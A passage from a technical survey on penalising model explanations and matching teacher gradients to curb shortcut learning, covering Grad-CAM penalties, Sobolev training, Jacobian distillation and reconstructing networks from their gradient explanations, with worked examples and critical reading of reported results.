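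Scoring groups allows a penalty that is hard to define with gradients. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit in a set of handwritten numerals its own colour, then inverted the colours in the test images. They penalised the scores of single pixels, which reveal colour but not shape. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to only 31%, but it stayed at 0.2% with the 2017 loss and reached 10%, the level of random guessing, with expected gradients.

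Their skin-cancer test used 21,654 images with the same kind of coloured-patch shortcut as the tests by Ghitu and colleagues. None of the malignant images had a patch. A program located the patches by colour, and the penalty pushed their scores towards zero. The results below are for test images without patches, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

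| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Labels only, without the patch images | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 2017 loss | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The penalty did only slightly better than discarding the images with patches. The test also contains no malignant lesion with a patch, the case in which the shortcut would do the most harm. Memory limits kept Rieger and colleagues from trying many settings for the 2017 loss, so its poor result is weak evidence against it. The 2017 loss had mixed results on skin images in a later comparison by Ghitu and colleagues.

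The networks also used rulers as a shortcut, both with and without the penalty. By a rough count, rulers appeared in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains an image network at one of its convolutional layers, usually the last. Such a layer consists of several maps, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Let Aᵏ be map k, let f_c be the network's score for class c, and let Z be the number of positions. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight, its average gradient, and adds up the weighted maps:

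wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, explanation = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ).

Like the 2017 penalty, this expression can be differentiated with respect to the weights during training. The gradients only go back to the chosen layer, so the penalty usually takes less compute. For one network that Chen and colleagues tested, a pass through the training data took 41 seconds with a Grad-CAM penalty, 56 with the 2017 loss and 35 with ordinary training.

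Draelos and Carin (2020) proved in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can produce a misleading explanation. For example, if a map has two positions with values A₁ = 1 and A₂ = 3, and the score is 2A₁, the average gradient is 1 and the explanation is (1, 3). This highlights the second position most, although the score doesn't depend on it. If the score is instead 2A₁ − 2A₂, the average gradient and the explanation are both zero, although the score depends on both positions. A penalty on the explanation would then be zero for any mask.

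Draelos and Carin instead multiply each value by its own gradient before adding up the maps. Many networks average each map from the last convolutional layer and then apply one linear layer. The gradient is then the same everywhere in a map, so the two methods agree at that layer. Even there, Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so it hides regions that count against a class. Each position in the last layer also depends on a large area of the image, so a shortcut elsewhere in the image can affect the values at positions that the mask permits.

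Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues tested whether penalizing one explanation also changes others in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022). The table shows their Decoy MNIST scores, in per cent, for how strongly each explanation focuses on the grey square. LIME, the third explanation, fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of an image.

| Penalty on | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
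|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Input gradient | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Contextual decomposition | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 |

The gradient and Grad-CAM penalties each nearly removed the square from the explanation they targeted but only reduced it in the others. A developer who checks a model with the same explanation used in training will therefore overestimate the improvement. Friedrich and colleagues also tested a method that rewards Grad-CAM for highlighting the right region instead of penalising the wrong one. On clothing images with grey squares, training with this method gave 58.2% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training.

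### Which output to differentiate

All these attributions explain some output of the network, and the choice of output matters. A classifier computes a score fᵢ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = e^(fᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ). Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding the same function g(x) to every score changes the gradients of the scores but not the predictions:

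e^(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = e^g e^(fᵢ) / (e^g Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)) = pᵢ

∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g, but ∇log pᵢ stays the same because pᵢ does.

A network can therefore reduce a penalty on score gradients without changing its predictions. In the two-feature example, suppose a network relies entirely on the shortcut x₂, with a score of 2x₂ for class 1 and 0 for class 0. Subtracting 2x₂ from both scores wherever x₂ is positive leaves every prediction unchanged. The correct class then has a constant score of zero in all the training examples whose label agrees with the shortcut (88% of the total), so a penalty on the gradient of the correct class's score is zero for these examples.

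Adding such a function does not lower the ordinary training loss, but it can lower a penalty on score gradients. Nagano and colleagues used a penalty of this kind for generated backgrounds. It helped on Waterbirds, which suggests that their network did not lower the penalty only by adding such a function. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients have the same problem when they explain a class score. Liu and Avci avoided it by explaining the probability.

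The shift does not affect the 2017 loss, which uses log probabilities, but the loss's penalty vanishes when all classes are equally likely. Penalising the gradient of the difference between two class scores would avoid both problems, since g cancels out and the difference has no factor that depends on confidence. Loss gradients can also be misleading. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that two models can have nearly the same loss values but very different loss gradients, since a tiny ripple in a function can have steep slopes.

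### Ranking regions by what the model needs

Chen and colleagues object to uniform suppression outside the mask, and they also claim that earlier penalties rely on attributions that may not reflect what the model uses. Their method divides an image into 50 regions and searches for a small set that is enough to support the prediction, adding one region at a time. It stops after ten regions or once the model's confidence exceeds 0.8, and it ranks the regions by the order in which it picked them.

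A ranking has no useful derivative, so the penalty instead acts on the support that a region gives to the prediction, which is a function of the model's outputs. To save time, Chen and colleagues apply the penalty only at every tenth training step, and only to images that the model classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.75. They therefore never apply it to images that the model confidently misclassifies because of a shortcut.

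They measured reliance on the right region by checking whether the explanation pointed to the object. On Saliency-Bench, a data set of everyday photographs, the share of explanations that did so rose from 43.6% to 54.6% for one network, compared with 51.5% for the best earlier method. But they scored every model with the attribution that their own method trains on, which favours that method. They also did not test their attribution with uniform suppression, or their selective rule with an older attribution, so it is unclear from the results which of the two faults mattered.

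The only test under changed conditions added random noise to the images. For CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, the method's lead over ordinary training shrank from 4.8 points on clean images to 1.6 on noisy ones. For another network, the lead grew from 0.9 to 4.1 points. Noise leaves the background in place, so neither result shows whether the models stopped using background shortcuts.

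Chen and colleagues also applied the idea to a model that operates Android phones, using 936 tasks in which it had to tap the right button. The penalty applied when the important parts of the screenshot lay outside that button. Successful taps rose from 84.6% to 89.2%. These percentages match 55 and 58 successes out of 65, so the gain may be three taps.

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) uses a similar search to change the training data instead of the loss. It finds small regions that change the model's decision and builds counterexamples from them.

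### Learning the mask during training

*From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents ALIGN, a method that aims to improve the reference masks. Masks drawn by people are expensive, and general segmentation models, which outline objects automatically, may pick out things that do not matter for the task. ALIGN instead trains a second network, the masker, to produce the masks. The masker learns to choose regions so that the classifier is confident when it is given only the region inside the mask and unconfident when it is given only the rest. Extra loss terms favour small, smooth masks. The classifier learns to match its Grad-CAM explanation to the mask, and training alternates between the two networks.

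The masker learns from the classifier's confidence, so the procedure is partly circular. If the classifier recognises cows by the grass, a mask of the grass satisfies the masker's objective. Tests on images from other sources are therefore especially important.

Hong and colleagues ran such tests on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections with the same five classes. They trained on one collection and tested on each of the others, which gives 12 pairs. ALIGN was the most accurate of the five methods on 8 pairs but did worse than ordinary training on the other 4. Its accuracy averaged 65.9% across the pairs, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training. The largest gain was 6.6 points and the largest loss was 7.6.

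Another experiment replaced the learned masks but kept the rest of the method, and tested the models on ordinary images from the same collections. Masks from Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, led to lower accuracy than training without an explanation penalty on all four collections. This supports the claim that poor masks do harm, although Hong and colleagues write that these masks improved performance. The learned masks led to higher accuracy than no penalty on three collections, by at most 1.3 points. On one of those three, using each pixel's brightness as the mask gave 86.90%, compared with 86.91% for the learned masks, so the gain there may have little to do with finding the right region.

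## Matching the gradients of a target model

An already trained model can supply a reference for any input without an annotator. Developers often have such a model when they use distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger target model (the teacher).

Matching a target model's outputs does not ensure that the gradients match. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) compares the derivatives of SDXL-Lightning, a fast image generator, with those of SDXL, the slower generator it was distilled from. The derivatives differed unusually strongly for 16 of 100 prompts, and the difference between the two models' outputs did not predict this.

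### Sobolev training

Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, proposed training a model on the target's values and derivatives together. The name comes from Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values. For a target f, a model m and training inputs xₙ, the loss is

L = Σₙ [ ℓ(m(xₙ), f(xₙ)) + ℓ₁(∇m(xₙ), ∇f(xₙ)) ],

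where ℓ and ℓ₁ measure the two errors, for example as squared differences. The method can include higher derivatives too. But many networks consist of ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, and the second derivatives of such a network are zero wherever they exist. The experiments therefore used only first derivatives.

When a model has several outputs, such as one per class, the gradient becomes a Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Computing it takes one backward pass for each output. To avoid this, Czarnecki and colleagues draw a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per output, and differentiate the sum of the outputs weighted by those entries. They do this for both the model and the target, using the same v, and penalise the difference between the two gradients.

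This works because the projected penalty is proportional to the full one on average. Let D be the difference between the two Jacobians, with k rows, and let ‖D‖² be the sum of its squared entries. If the penalty squares the difference, then

E‖Dᵀv‖² = ‖D‖²/k.

For example, if D has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the penalty is 9 for v = (1, 0) and 1 for v = (0, 1). On average it is 5, half of ‖D‖² = 10.

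Czarnecki and colleagues proved that ReLU networks can approximate any continuously differentiable function and its gradient as closely as desired on a bounded region. But no model can match both the target function and the reference gradients everywhere if those gradients are not the function's true gradients. On a finite training set, though, some network can fit any combination of values and gradients exactly. A model can therefore perfectly fit both the training labels and a mask that contradicts them, as in the example of the curved asthma term. A target model's values and gradients never conflict, because they come from the same function.

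These results show that suitable networks exist, but not that training finds them. Cocola and Hand (2020) proved in *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* that training does find them for sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks, if the training inputs are distinct and training proceeds in infinitely small steps. The width their theorem requires grows at least with the sixth power of the number of examples, so the theorem does not cover networks of practical size.

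In their first experiment, Czarnecki and colleagues trained small networks on 20, 100 or 10,000 points to reproduce seven functions used to test optimisation methods. Training on the functions' derivatives as well as their values greatly reduced the test error on six of the functions, often by orders of magnitude. The advantage was largest with few points but remained with 10,000.

The exception was Ackley's function, which they had included as a likely weak point because small, rapid waves cover its surface. With few points, training on values alone worked better. A simpler function, x + 0.1 sin(100x), shows why. Its value is never more than 0.1 away from x, but its slope, 1 + 10 cos(100x), varies between −9 and 11. A few slopes therefore give almost no information about the overall trend, and a model that matches them can be very inaccurate between the points. With enough points to capture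 the waves, Sobolev training did better on Ackley's function too.

The second experiment distilled agents that played the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders into smaller student networks. The researchers recorded 100,000 game states per agent, trained the students on some of them and tested on separate episodes. Adding random projections of the Jacobian to the loss brought the students' action probabilities closer to the agent's in all three games, especially with little training data. The improvement was small in Pong, where the agent's choice rarely matters because the ball is usually far away. The researchers measured the students' agreement with the agent, not their game scores.

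A third experiment used loss values to improve predictions of gradients. In ordinary training, a layer cannot update until a gradient arrives from the output. Synthetic gradients remove this delay by having a small extra network predict the gradient from the layer's activations, the numbers it passes on. On CIFAR-10, training the extra network on both the loss and its gradient gave the image classifier 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for the loss alone and 88.5% for the gradient alone. On ImageNet, with the classifier split into four parts, the combination put the right class among the top five guesses for 87.4% of images, compared with 92.3% for ordinary training.

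Sobolev training has since spread to other fields. For instance, *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) covers it as an advanced method for networks that solve differential equations.

### The link to noisy inputs

Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed that matching gradients is closely related to matching outputs on slightly noisy inputs. Let d(x) = T(x) − S(x) be the difference between one output of the teacher and the same output of the student. Add normally distributed noise ξ to the input, with independent entries of mean zero and variance σ². For small noise,

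d(x + ξ) ≈ d + ξ·∇d + ½ ξᵀHξ,

where H is the table of second derivatives of d, and d, ∇d and H are all taken at x. Now square this and average over the noise. The product of d and ξ·∇d averages to zero because the noise does. The square of ξ·∇d averages to σ²‖∇d‖², since the entries of ξ are independent. The product of d and ξᵀHξ averages to σ²d·tr(H), where tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives of d with respect to each feature. The remaining terms are zero or of order σ⁴, so

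E[d(x + ξ)²] ≈ d² + σ²‖∇d‖² + σ²d·tr(H).

The first term is the usual distillation loss and the second is the gradient-matching penalty. Srinivas and Fleuret omit the third because they treat both networks as linear near x. This is correct for ReLU networks as long as the noise does not carry the input across a kink, a point where the slope changes. The third term also vanishes when the outputs agree, but it can be substantial in a curved network. For example, if d(x) = x², then at x = 1 the gradient term is 4σ² and the curvature term is 2σ². Together they give the 6σ² in the exact average, 1 + 6σ² + 3σ⁴.

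A developer can therefore get a similar effect by matching outputs on noisy copies of the inputs, without differentiating twice. But each noisy copy tests only one random direction, and an image has thousands of directions.

The derivation also gives a measure of the difference between gradients, which for a squared loss on the outputs is the squared distance. The corresponding formula for cross-entropy divides by the student's probabilities, which can be close to zero, and Srinivas and Fleuret found it less stable. If fixed labels replace the teacher, the target gradient is zero, so the penalty shrinks all the student's gradients, as in Drucker and Le Cun's method. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a strong penalty of this kind raised accuracy under heavy noise from 17.7% to 45.0% but lowered it on clean images from 64.8% to 61.4%.

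### Gains with little data

Srinivas and Fleuret then distilled a nine-layer network, trained on all of CIFAR-100, into a four-layer student trained on only part of the data. To save computation, they matched only the gradient of the output for the correct class. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent.

| Training signal | 1 image per class | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
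| Labels only | 5.7 | 13.9 | 20.0 | 37.6 | 44.9 | 54.3 |
| Labels and teacher's outputs | 12.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 56.7 |
| Labels, outputs and gradients | 13.8 | 33.4 | 39.6 | 49.5 | 52.4 | 54.6 |

Matching the gradients added 6.4 points with five images per class but subtracted 2.1 points with the full data set. Without the labels, it subtracted 5.3 points on the full set. The student may be too small to match everything, so with plenty of data, matching the gradients may only make it worse at matching the outputs. Srinivas and Fleuret did not test this explanation.

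They also tried transfer learning, which uses a network trained on one data set to help with another. The teacher was trained on ImageNet, and the student had to classify about 6,000 indoor photographs into 67 types of scene. The two networks had different architectures, so the researchers could not copy the weights. Instead, they gave the student two sets of outputs, one trained to predict the scene labels and the other to reproduce the teacher's ImageNet outputs on the scene photographs.

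At first the gradient penalty failed because training could not reduce it. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that the signal from the second derivatives fades as it passes through many layers. Matching gradients at intermediate layers worked better. At each position in such a layer, they summed the squared activations to form an attention map, then matched the gradient of the map's largest value. Compared with matching outputs and attention maps alone, this raised accuracy from 16.5% to 18.0% with five images per class, and from 67.2% to 67.3% with all the images. A student that was itself pretrained on ImageNet did much better, reaching 25.9% and 71.4%.

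Even at the shallowest layer tested, training removed only 26% of the gradient mismatch, and at the deepest it removed about 1%. Adding a gradient-matching term to the loss therefore does not guarantee that a deep network's gradients will match the target's.

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, report much larger gains for simulated robots that learn from recordings to reach any given goal. When the goals in training were far in the future, the robots' policies became less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the current state, which made them worse even at reaching nearby goals. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a policy trained only on nearby goals as the teacher for a policy that handles distant ones. The student matches the teacher's actions and their derivatives with respect to the current state.

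Adding the derivatives raised the success rate in 13 of 16 environments. In tasks with three cubes, the rate rose from 4% to 30%. The results for the version without derivatives come from earlier work, and Zhou and colleagues note that differences in network architecture may explain part of the gains in the walking tasks.

In one of their tests, which is close to the problem of irrelevant features, the robot has to move a single cube while two others lie nearby. Matching the teacher's gradients raised success from 18% to 74%, while two penalties that only shrank the gradients gave 17% and 24%. The student therefore benefited from the particular pattern in the teacher's gradients, since smaller gradients alone were not enough. The student also became more sensitive to the goal, although the penalty did not include gradients with respect to the goal.

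### Inheriting the teacher's reasons

Suppose the teacher in the model with two features that always agree in training has weights (2, 0), so it uses only the genuine feature. Students with weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all reproduce its outputs on the training data, but only the first also matches its gradient. If the teacher instead relies on the shortcut, with weights (0, 2), gradient matching leads the student to the same weights, and the student fails whenever the features disagree. A human mask on the shortcut would favour (2, 0) whichever weights the teacher had.

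Mitchell and Thrun gave less weight to gradients from networks that predicted badly. This safeguard would not help against a teacher that uses a shortcut, because such a teacher predicts well on the training data.

Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, tested how well students learn from a good teacher when the training data contain a spurious correlation. The teachers were ImageNet networks, and the students had to tell five kinds of wading bird apart. Every photograph had a handwritten digit in one corner, which matched the type of bird in the training images but was random in the test images. The teachers ignored the digits and classified at least 97% of the test images correctly. The table shows the students' accuracy in per cent for three pairs of networks. Guessing would give 20%.

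| What the student matches | Small ResNet | MobileNet | EfficientFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 45.6 | 32.0 | 24.0 |
| Outputs and attention maps | 52.0 | 29.3 | 24.3 |
| Outputs and task-relevant activations | 86.4 | 66.9 | 58.3 |

Matching outputs alone failed because the digits predicted the teacher's answers on every training image. Matching attention maps, a simple kind of explanation, barely helped. The most successful method, SubDistill, identifies the part of the teacher's internal activations that matters for the five birds and trains the student to match it.

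Chormai and colleagues also replaced one patch of the image at a time and measured how much the output changed. Students trained to match only the teacher's outputs relied mainly on the digit. Of the three methods they compared, only SubDistill produced a student whose important patches correlated positively with the teacher's. Since SubDistill does not train on explanations, this check is independent of its training objective. However, the researchers chose every method's settings using validation images with random digits, which a developer unaware of the shortcut would not have.

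Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, trained students to match explanations directly. Their loss is

L = L_outputs + λ(1 − cos(E_T, E_S)),

where E_T and E_S are the explanations of the teacher and the student for the class that the teacher predicts. The cosine compares their patterns and ignores their overall size. For ordinary networks, the explanations came from Grad-CAM.

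They tested the method on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the type of bird in every training image. An earlier project had trained the teacher to rely on the bird. The teacher was 61.2% accurate on the shifted test, in which every bird appears on the wrong background. The table gives the accuracy of four students in per cent.

| Student | Outputs only | Outputs and explanations |
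|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5 | 32.2 |
| EfficientNet | 27.5 | 37.8 |
| MobileNet | 22.3 | 36.0 |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1 | 37.0 |

There are only two classes, so every wrong answer on this test is the class associated with the background. Students that matched only outputs gave that answer for 73% to 80% of the images, and those that also matched explanations gave it for 62% to 68%. Explanation matching closed about a third of the gap to the teacher, but all four students still classified more images by the background than by the bird. The validation images again included shifted ones.

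Longer training and mixup, which blends pairs of training images, also brought students closer to the teacher. This fits the link between gradients and noise, since both methods train the student on more of the teacher's outputs between the original images. As with gradient matching, the benefit of matching explanations on ordinary tests depended on the amount of data. It raised accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9% with 50 ImageNet images per class, but with the full data set accuracy was 71.8% with or without it.

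Distillation from teachers that predict for bad reasons has been studied less. *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared distillation methods on digits whose colour usually predicts the label in training and usually contradicts it in the test. The teacher was 11.9% accurate on the test. Students from 16 distillation methods scored between 9.9% and 13.0%, so none avoided the shortcut. But a student trained without a teacher scored 11.0%, so the training data alone were enough to cause the failure. The experiment does not show how much the teacher contributed.

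*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) recommends cleaning the teacher's training data first, starting with the shortcuts a network learns most easily, because these do the most harm.

### Large outputs and vocabularies

The size of the Jacobian is a serious obstacle for large models. A classifier that sorts colour images of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 classes takes about 150,000 input numbers, so its Jacobian has about 150 million entries. The Jacobian is even larger for language models, which assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in their vocabulary. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and reads 1,000 tokens, each represented by 1,000 numbers, the Jacobian for predicting a single next token has 50 billion entries.

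Jafari, Rezagholizadeh and Ghodsi (2023) argue in *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks* that random projections also take too much computation, because they require the full Jacobian first. But the developer can avoid computing the full Jacobian by combining the outputs before differentiating, as Czarnecki and colleagues do. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random projection also gives similar weight to every token, though only a few are plausible in any one place. Matching only the gradient of the correct token's output, as Srinivas and Fleuret did with classes, avoids this problem but leaves the gradients of the other tokens' outputs unconstrained.

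Jafari and colleagues replace the Jacobian with the gradient of a single number, the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs:

∇‖S − T‖² = 2(J_S − J_T)ᵀ(S − T).

This vector has only as many entries as the input. It is zero whenever the outputs agree, no matter how much the two Jacobians differ, so a penalty on it could miss a shortcut. Jafari and colleagues instead use it to search for inputs on which the models disagree. They move each training example a few steps in the direction of this gradient, compute the teacher's output at the new point, and add the new point and its output to the student's training data.

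In the two-feature model, suppose the teacher has weights (2, 0) and the student has weights (0.1, 2). At the training example (1, 1), they nearly agree, with scores of 2 and 2.1. The gradient of the squared difference with respect to the input is (−0.38, 0.4), so the search lowers the genuine feature and raises the shortcut. This creates the kind of example that the training data lack, and the teacher gives the right answer for it. A teacher that used the shortcut would give wrong answers.

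On handwritten digits, the method raised the accuracy of a student 160 times smaller than its teacher to 91.5%. Ordinary distillation with random noise added to the images gave 88.0%, and training on labels alone gave 87.6%. Random noise helped little, and choosing the direction mattered more. The researchers did not test the student on shifted data.

A word can't be changed by a small amount, so for text, Jafari and colleagues differentiate with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. The student's embeddings usually have a different length from the teacher's, so the method converts one into the other with a fixed linear map calculated from the two embedding tables. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the method improved the average score by 1.5 points.

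Developers can also reduce the teacher's computation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues computed the teacher's outputs and explanations once per image, then cropped and flipped the explanations together with the images during training. With 50 ImageNet images per class, using the stored explanations raised accuracy from 33.4% to 38.7%. Recomputing both the outputs and explanations for each altered image gave 45.4%.

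## How many gradients determine a function

Matching gradients helped most in experiments with little training data. A possible reason is that a function's gradient at one input contains one number for every input feature, while its value there is a single number. If the function has a fixed number of unknown parameters, each extra number can determine one more of them, so a learner with gradients should need fewer examples.

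The linear risk score f(a, r, s) = 0.3a + 0.5r − 0.4s has three weights. A learner who sees only scores needs three sufficiently different patients to work out the weights. One gradient is enough to find all three, because the input gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. If the score also contains an unknown constant, the learner needs four scores, or one score and one gradient.

A polynomial of degree n has n + 1 coefficients. Values and slopes at k points supply 2k numbers, which determine any polynomial of degree up to 2k − 1. To see this, suppose two such polynomials have the same values and slopes at all k points. Their difference has value zero and slope zero at each point xᵢ, so it is divisible by (x − xᵢ)². It is therefore divisible by the product of these k factors, which has degree 2k. Since the difference has degree at most 2k − 1, it must be zero, so the two polynomials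 are identical.

A polynomial of degree n thus needs (n + 1)/2 points, rounded up. Czarnecki and colleagues give n/2, rounded up, which is one point too few when n is even. For n = 2, their formula gives one point, but 0 and x² both have value 0 and slope 0 at x = 0.

The count also assumes that the learner gets the value and the slope at the same points. The values at −1 and 1 and the slope at 0 are three numbers, but they don't determine a quadratic. The polynomial x² − 1 is zero at −1 and 1 and has slope zero at 0, so adding any multiple of it to a quadratic changes none of the three numbers.

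Czarnecki and colleagues also consider bell curves with unknown centre and width. The value and slope at one point determine both, whereas the values at two points do not, because bell curves of different widths can cross twice. Another example is a function made of separate linear pieces with known boundaries. With d input features, determining each piece takes d + 1 values, or one value and one gradient. ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, so using gradients might reduce the number of points needed by a factor of d + 1. Czarnecki and colleagues offer this only as an intuition, because the pieces of a network share weights and their boundaries move during training.

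### Recovering a two-layer network

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved this intuition for one kind of network in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. A company may want to explain its model's decisions to customers without revealing the model. Many explanations are based on input gradients, so they asked how many gradients a customer would need to reconstruct the model.

Their theorem covers networks of the form

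f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0),

with d inputs and h hidden units. Each Aᵢ is a list of d weights, and each wᵢ is a single output weight. The learner knows h, chooses any inputs it likes, and receives the value and the gradient of f at each.

Hidden unit i is active, meaning its output is above zero, on one side of the boundary Aᵢ·x = 0. The h boundaries divide the input space into regions. Inside each region the same units are active, so f is linear and its gradient is constant, equal to the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the active units. When an input crosses only boundary i, unit i switches on or off, which adds wᵢAᵢ to the gradient or subtracts it.

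The learner looks for these changes along a random straight line, which crosses each boundary once. It compares the gradients at the left end and the midpoint of the search interval. If they differ, the left half contains a boundary, and the learner searches there. Otherwise it searches the right half. It keeps halving until the interval is so short that it almost certainly contains only one boundary, and records the difference between the gradients at the two ends. It then searches the rest of the line for the next boundary. After h searches it has the vector wᵢAᵢ for every unit, though each may have the wrong sign.

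On the line from (−1, −2) to (2, 1), the function f(x) = 2 max(x₁, 0) − 3 max(x₂, 0) has gradient (0, 0) at the start, (2, 0) at the midpoint (0.5, −0.5) and (2, −3) at the end. The gradient differs between the start and the midpoint, so the first boundary is in the first half of the line. Further halving converges to the point where x₁ = 0 and the gradient changes by (2, 0). The next search finds the change of (0, −3) where x₂ = 0.

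A gradient change of (2, 0) does not show on which side of the boundary the unit is active, because 2 max(x₁, 0) and 2 max(−x₁, 0) both change the gradient by (2, 0) as x₁ rises through zero. The values of f show which unit it is, since f is 2 at (1, 0) and 0 at (−1, 0), and the mirror-image unit would give 0 and 2. For a general network, Milli and colleagues use the values at h points in one region and at their mirror images, the points −x. A unit that is active at x is inactive at −x, so the values give 2h independent linear equations, and their solution contains the sign and orientation of every unit.

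The main assumption is that the vectors Aᵢ are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. This ensures that no two regions have the same gradient, but it excludes any network with more hidden units than inputs. The units also contain no constants, so every boundary passes through the origin. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) covers one-hidden-layer networks without assuming independence, and it cites an exact method for three-layer networks. Both methods use values instead of gradients.

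### What the saving amounts to

The number of gradient queries in the theorem is proportional to h log h and does not depend on the number of inputs, d. Any method that uses only values needs a number of queries at least proportional to dh.

Suppose the network reads images of 28 by 28 pixels and has 100 hidden units, so d = 784 and h = 100. It has 78,400 weights in the hidden layer and 100 output weights, or 78,500 parameters. Each query returns 784 derivatives and one value, so any method needs at least 100 queries to determine the parameters. If each query returned only the value, it would need at least 78,500.

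The method needs more gradients than the minimum. If the hidden units' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, the bounds in the proof give about 44 halvings per unit, or 4,400 gradients in total, for a 95% chance of success. Milli and colleagues also describe a version without gradients, which estimates each derivative from the difference between the function's values at two nearby points. It would need roughly 3.4 million values.

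Gradients reduce the number of queries here, but not the amount of information the learner must receive, since each gradient contains 784 numbers. The reduction matters when additional inputs are hard to obtain and their gradients are easy to compute. This is usually the case if the reference is a target model, because software can compute a full gradient with a small multiple of the computation needed for one output. A person cannot write down 784 derivatives for an image, and a mask marking irrelevant pixels contains much less information than a gradient.

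### Copying trained networks

Milli and colleagues also tried to copy networks for which they had no theorem. Without using the true labels, they trained a new network to match the original's outputs and gradients on a limited number of images. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 test images and compared it with that of a copy trained on outputs alone.

On MNIST's handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy with 10 queries that included gradients, but needed 1,000 with outputs alone. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network needed 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger image networks, gradients reduced the queries needed for 75% accuracy by only a factor of ten.

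Gradients reduced the number of queries by a factor much smaller than the number of inputs, and this factor shrank as the networks became more complex. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the reduction would have been a factor in the thousands if every derivative were as informative as an output. Even VGG11 and ResNet-18 are small by current standards, so these 2018 results give little reason to expect a hundredfold reduction for today's models.

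Gradients also helped more when the copy had a suitable architecture. When a two-layer network copied a one-layer network, gradients reduced the number of queries needed a hundredfold. When a one-layer network copied a two-layer network, they initially reduced it only tenfold. Gradients also reduced the number tenfold when VGG11 copied ResNet-18, but they helped very little when ResNet-18 copied VGG11.

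The researchers also queried the models with random noise instead of images, as an outsider without suitable images might have to. The copy of the MNIST convolutional network was 84% accurate on real digits after 10 queries with gradients, but only 71% accurate after 10,000 queries without them. Smoothing the gradients, by averaging them over several noisy versions of each input, made almost no difference to how quickly the copies learned, so a company could not protect its model by publishing smoothed gradients instead of raw ones.

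The theorem for two-layer networks guarantees that the copy computes the same function as the original. High accuracy on test images does not.

### Bumps around the training points

A finite number of gradients can determine a function only if the number of parameters is fixed and small enough. A more flexible network can have any gradient at a finite set of points while barely changing its behaviour anywhere else.

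We can change the slope of a function by a at the point x₀ by adding a small bump. Within a distance ε of x₀, the bump equals a(x − x₀), so at x₀ its value is zero and its slope is a. Beyond that distance it returns to zero in a straight line, and it stays at zero from a distance of 2ε. The bump never exceeds |a|ε in size, so we can make its effect on the output as small as we like by shrinking ε, and the slope at x₀ still changes by a. The bump has four kinks, so four ReLU units can produce it.

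The two-feature model shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose a network relies entirely on the shortcut, with the score 2x₂, and we add bumps with slope 2 at x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, and bumps with slope −2 at x₂ = −1 and x₂ = 1. Both features take only the values −1 and 1, where all four bumps are zero, so the score is still 2x₂ for every example, including those in the shifted test. But the gradient is now (2, 0) at every example, as it would be if the network used only the genuine feature.

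This network incurs no penalty when the mask covers the shortcut, and it perfectly matches a good teacher's outputs and gradients on the training data. Someone who inspected its gradients on the shifted test would also find nothing wrong, even though its predictions there would still follow the shortcut.

Czarnecki and colleagues use similar bumps in their proof about finite training sets, but each bump has the desired value as well as the desired slope. With several input features, two training points may share a coordinate, so a bump for one would also affect the other. They avoid this by first choosing new coordinates in which all the points differ.

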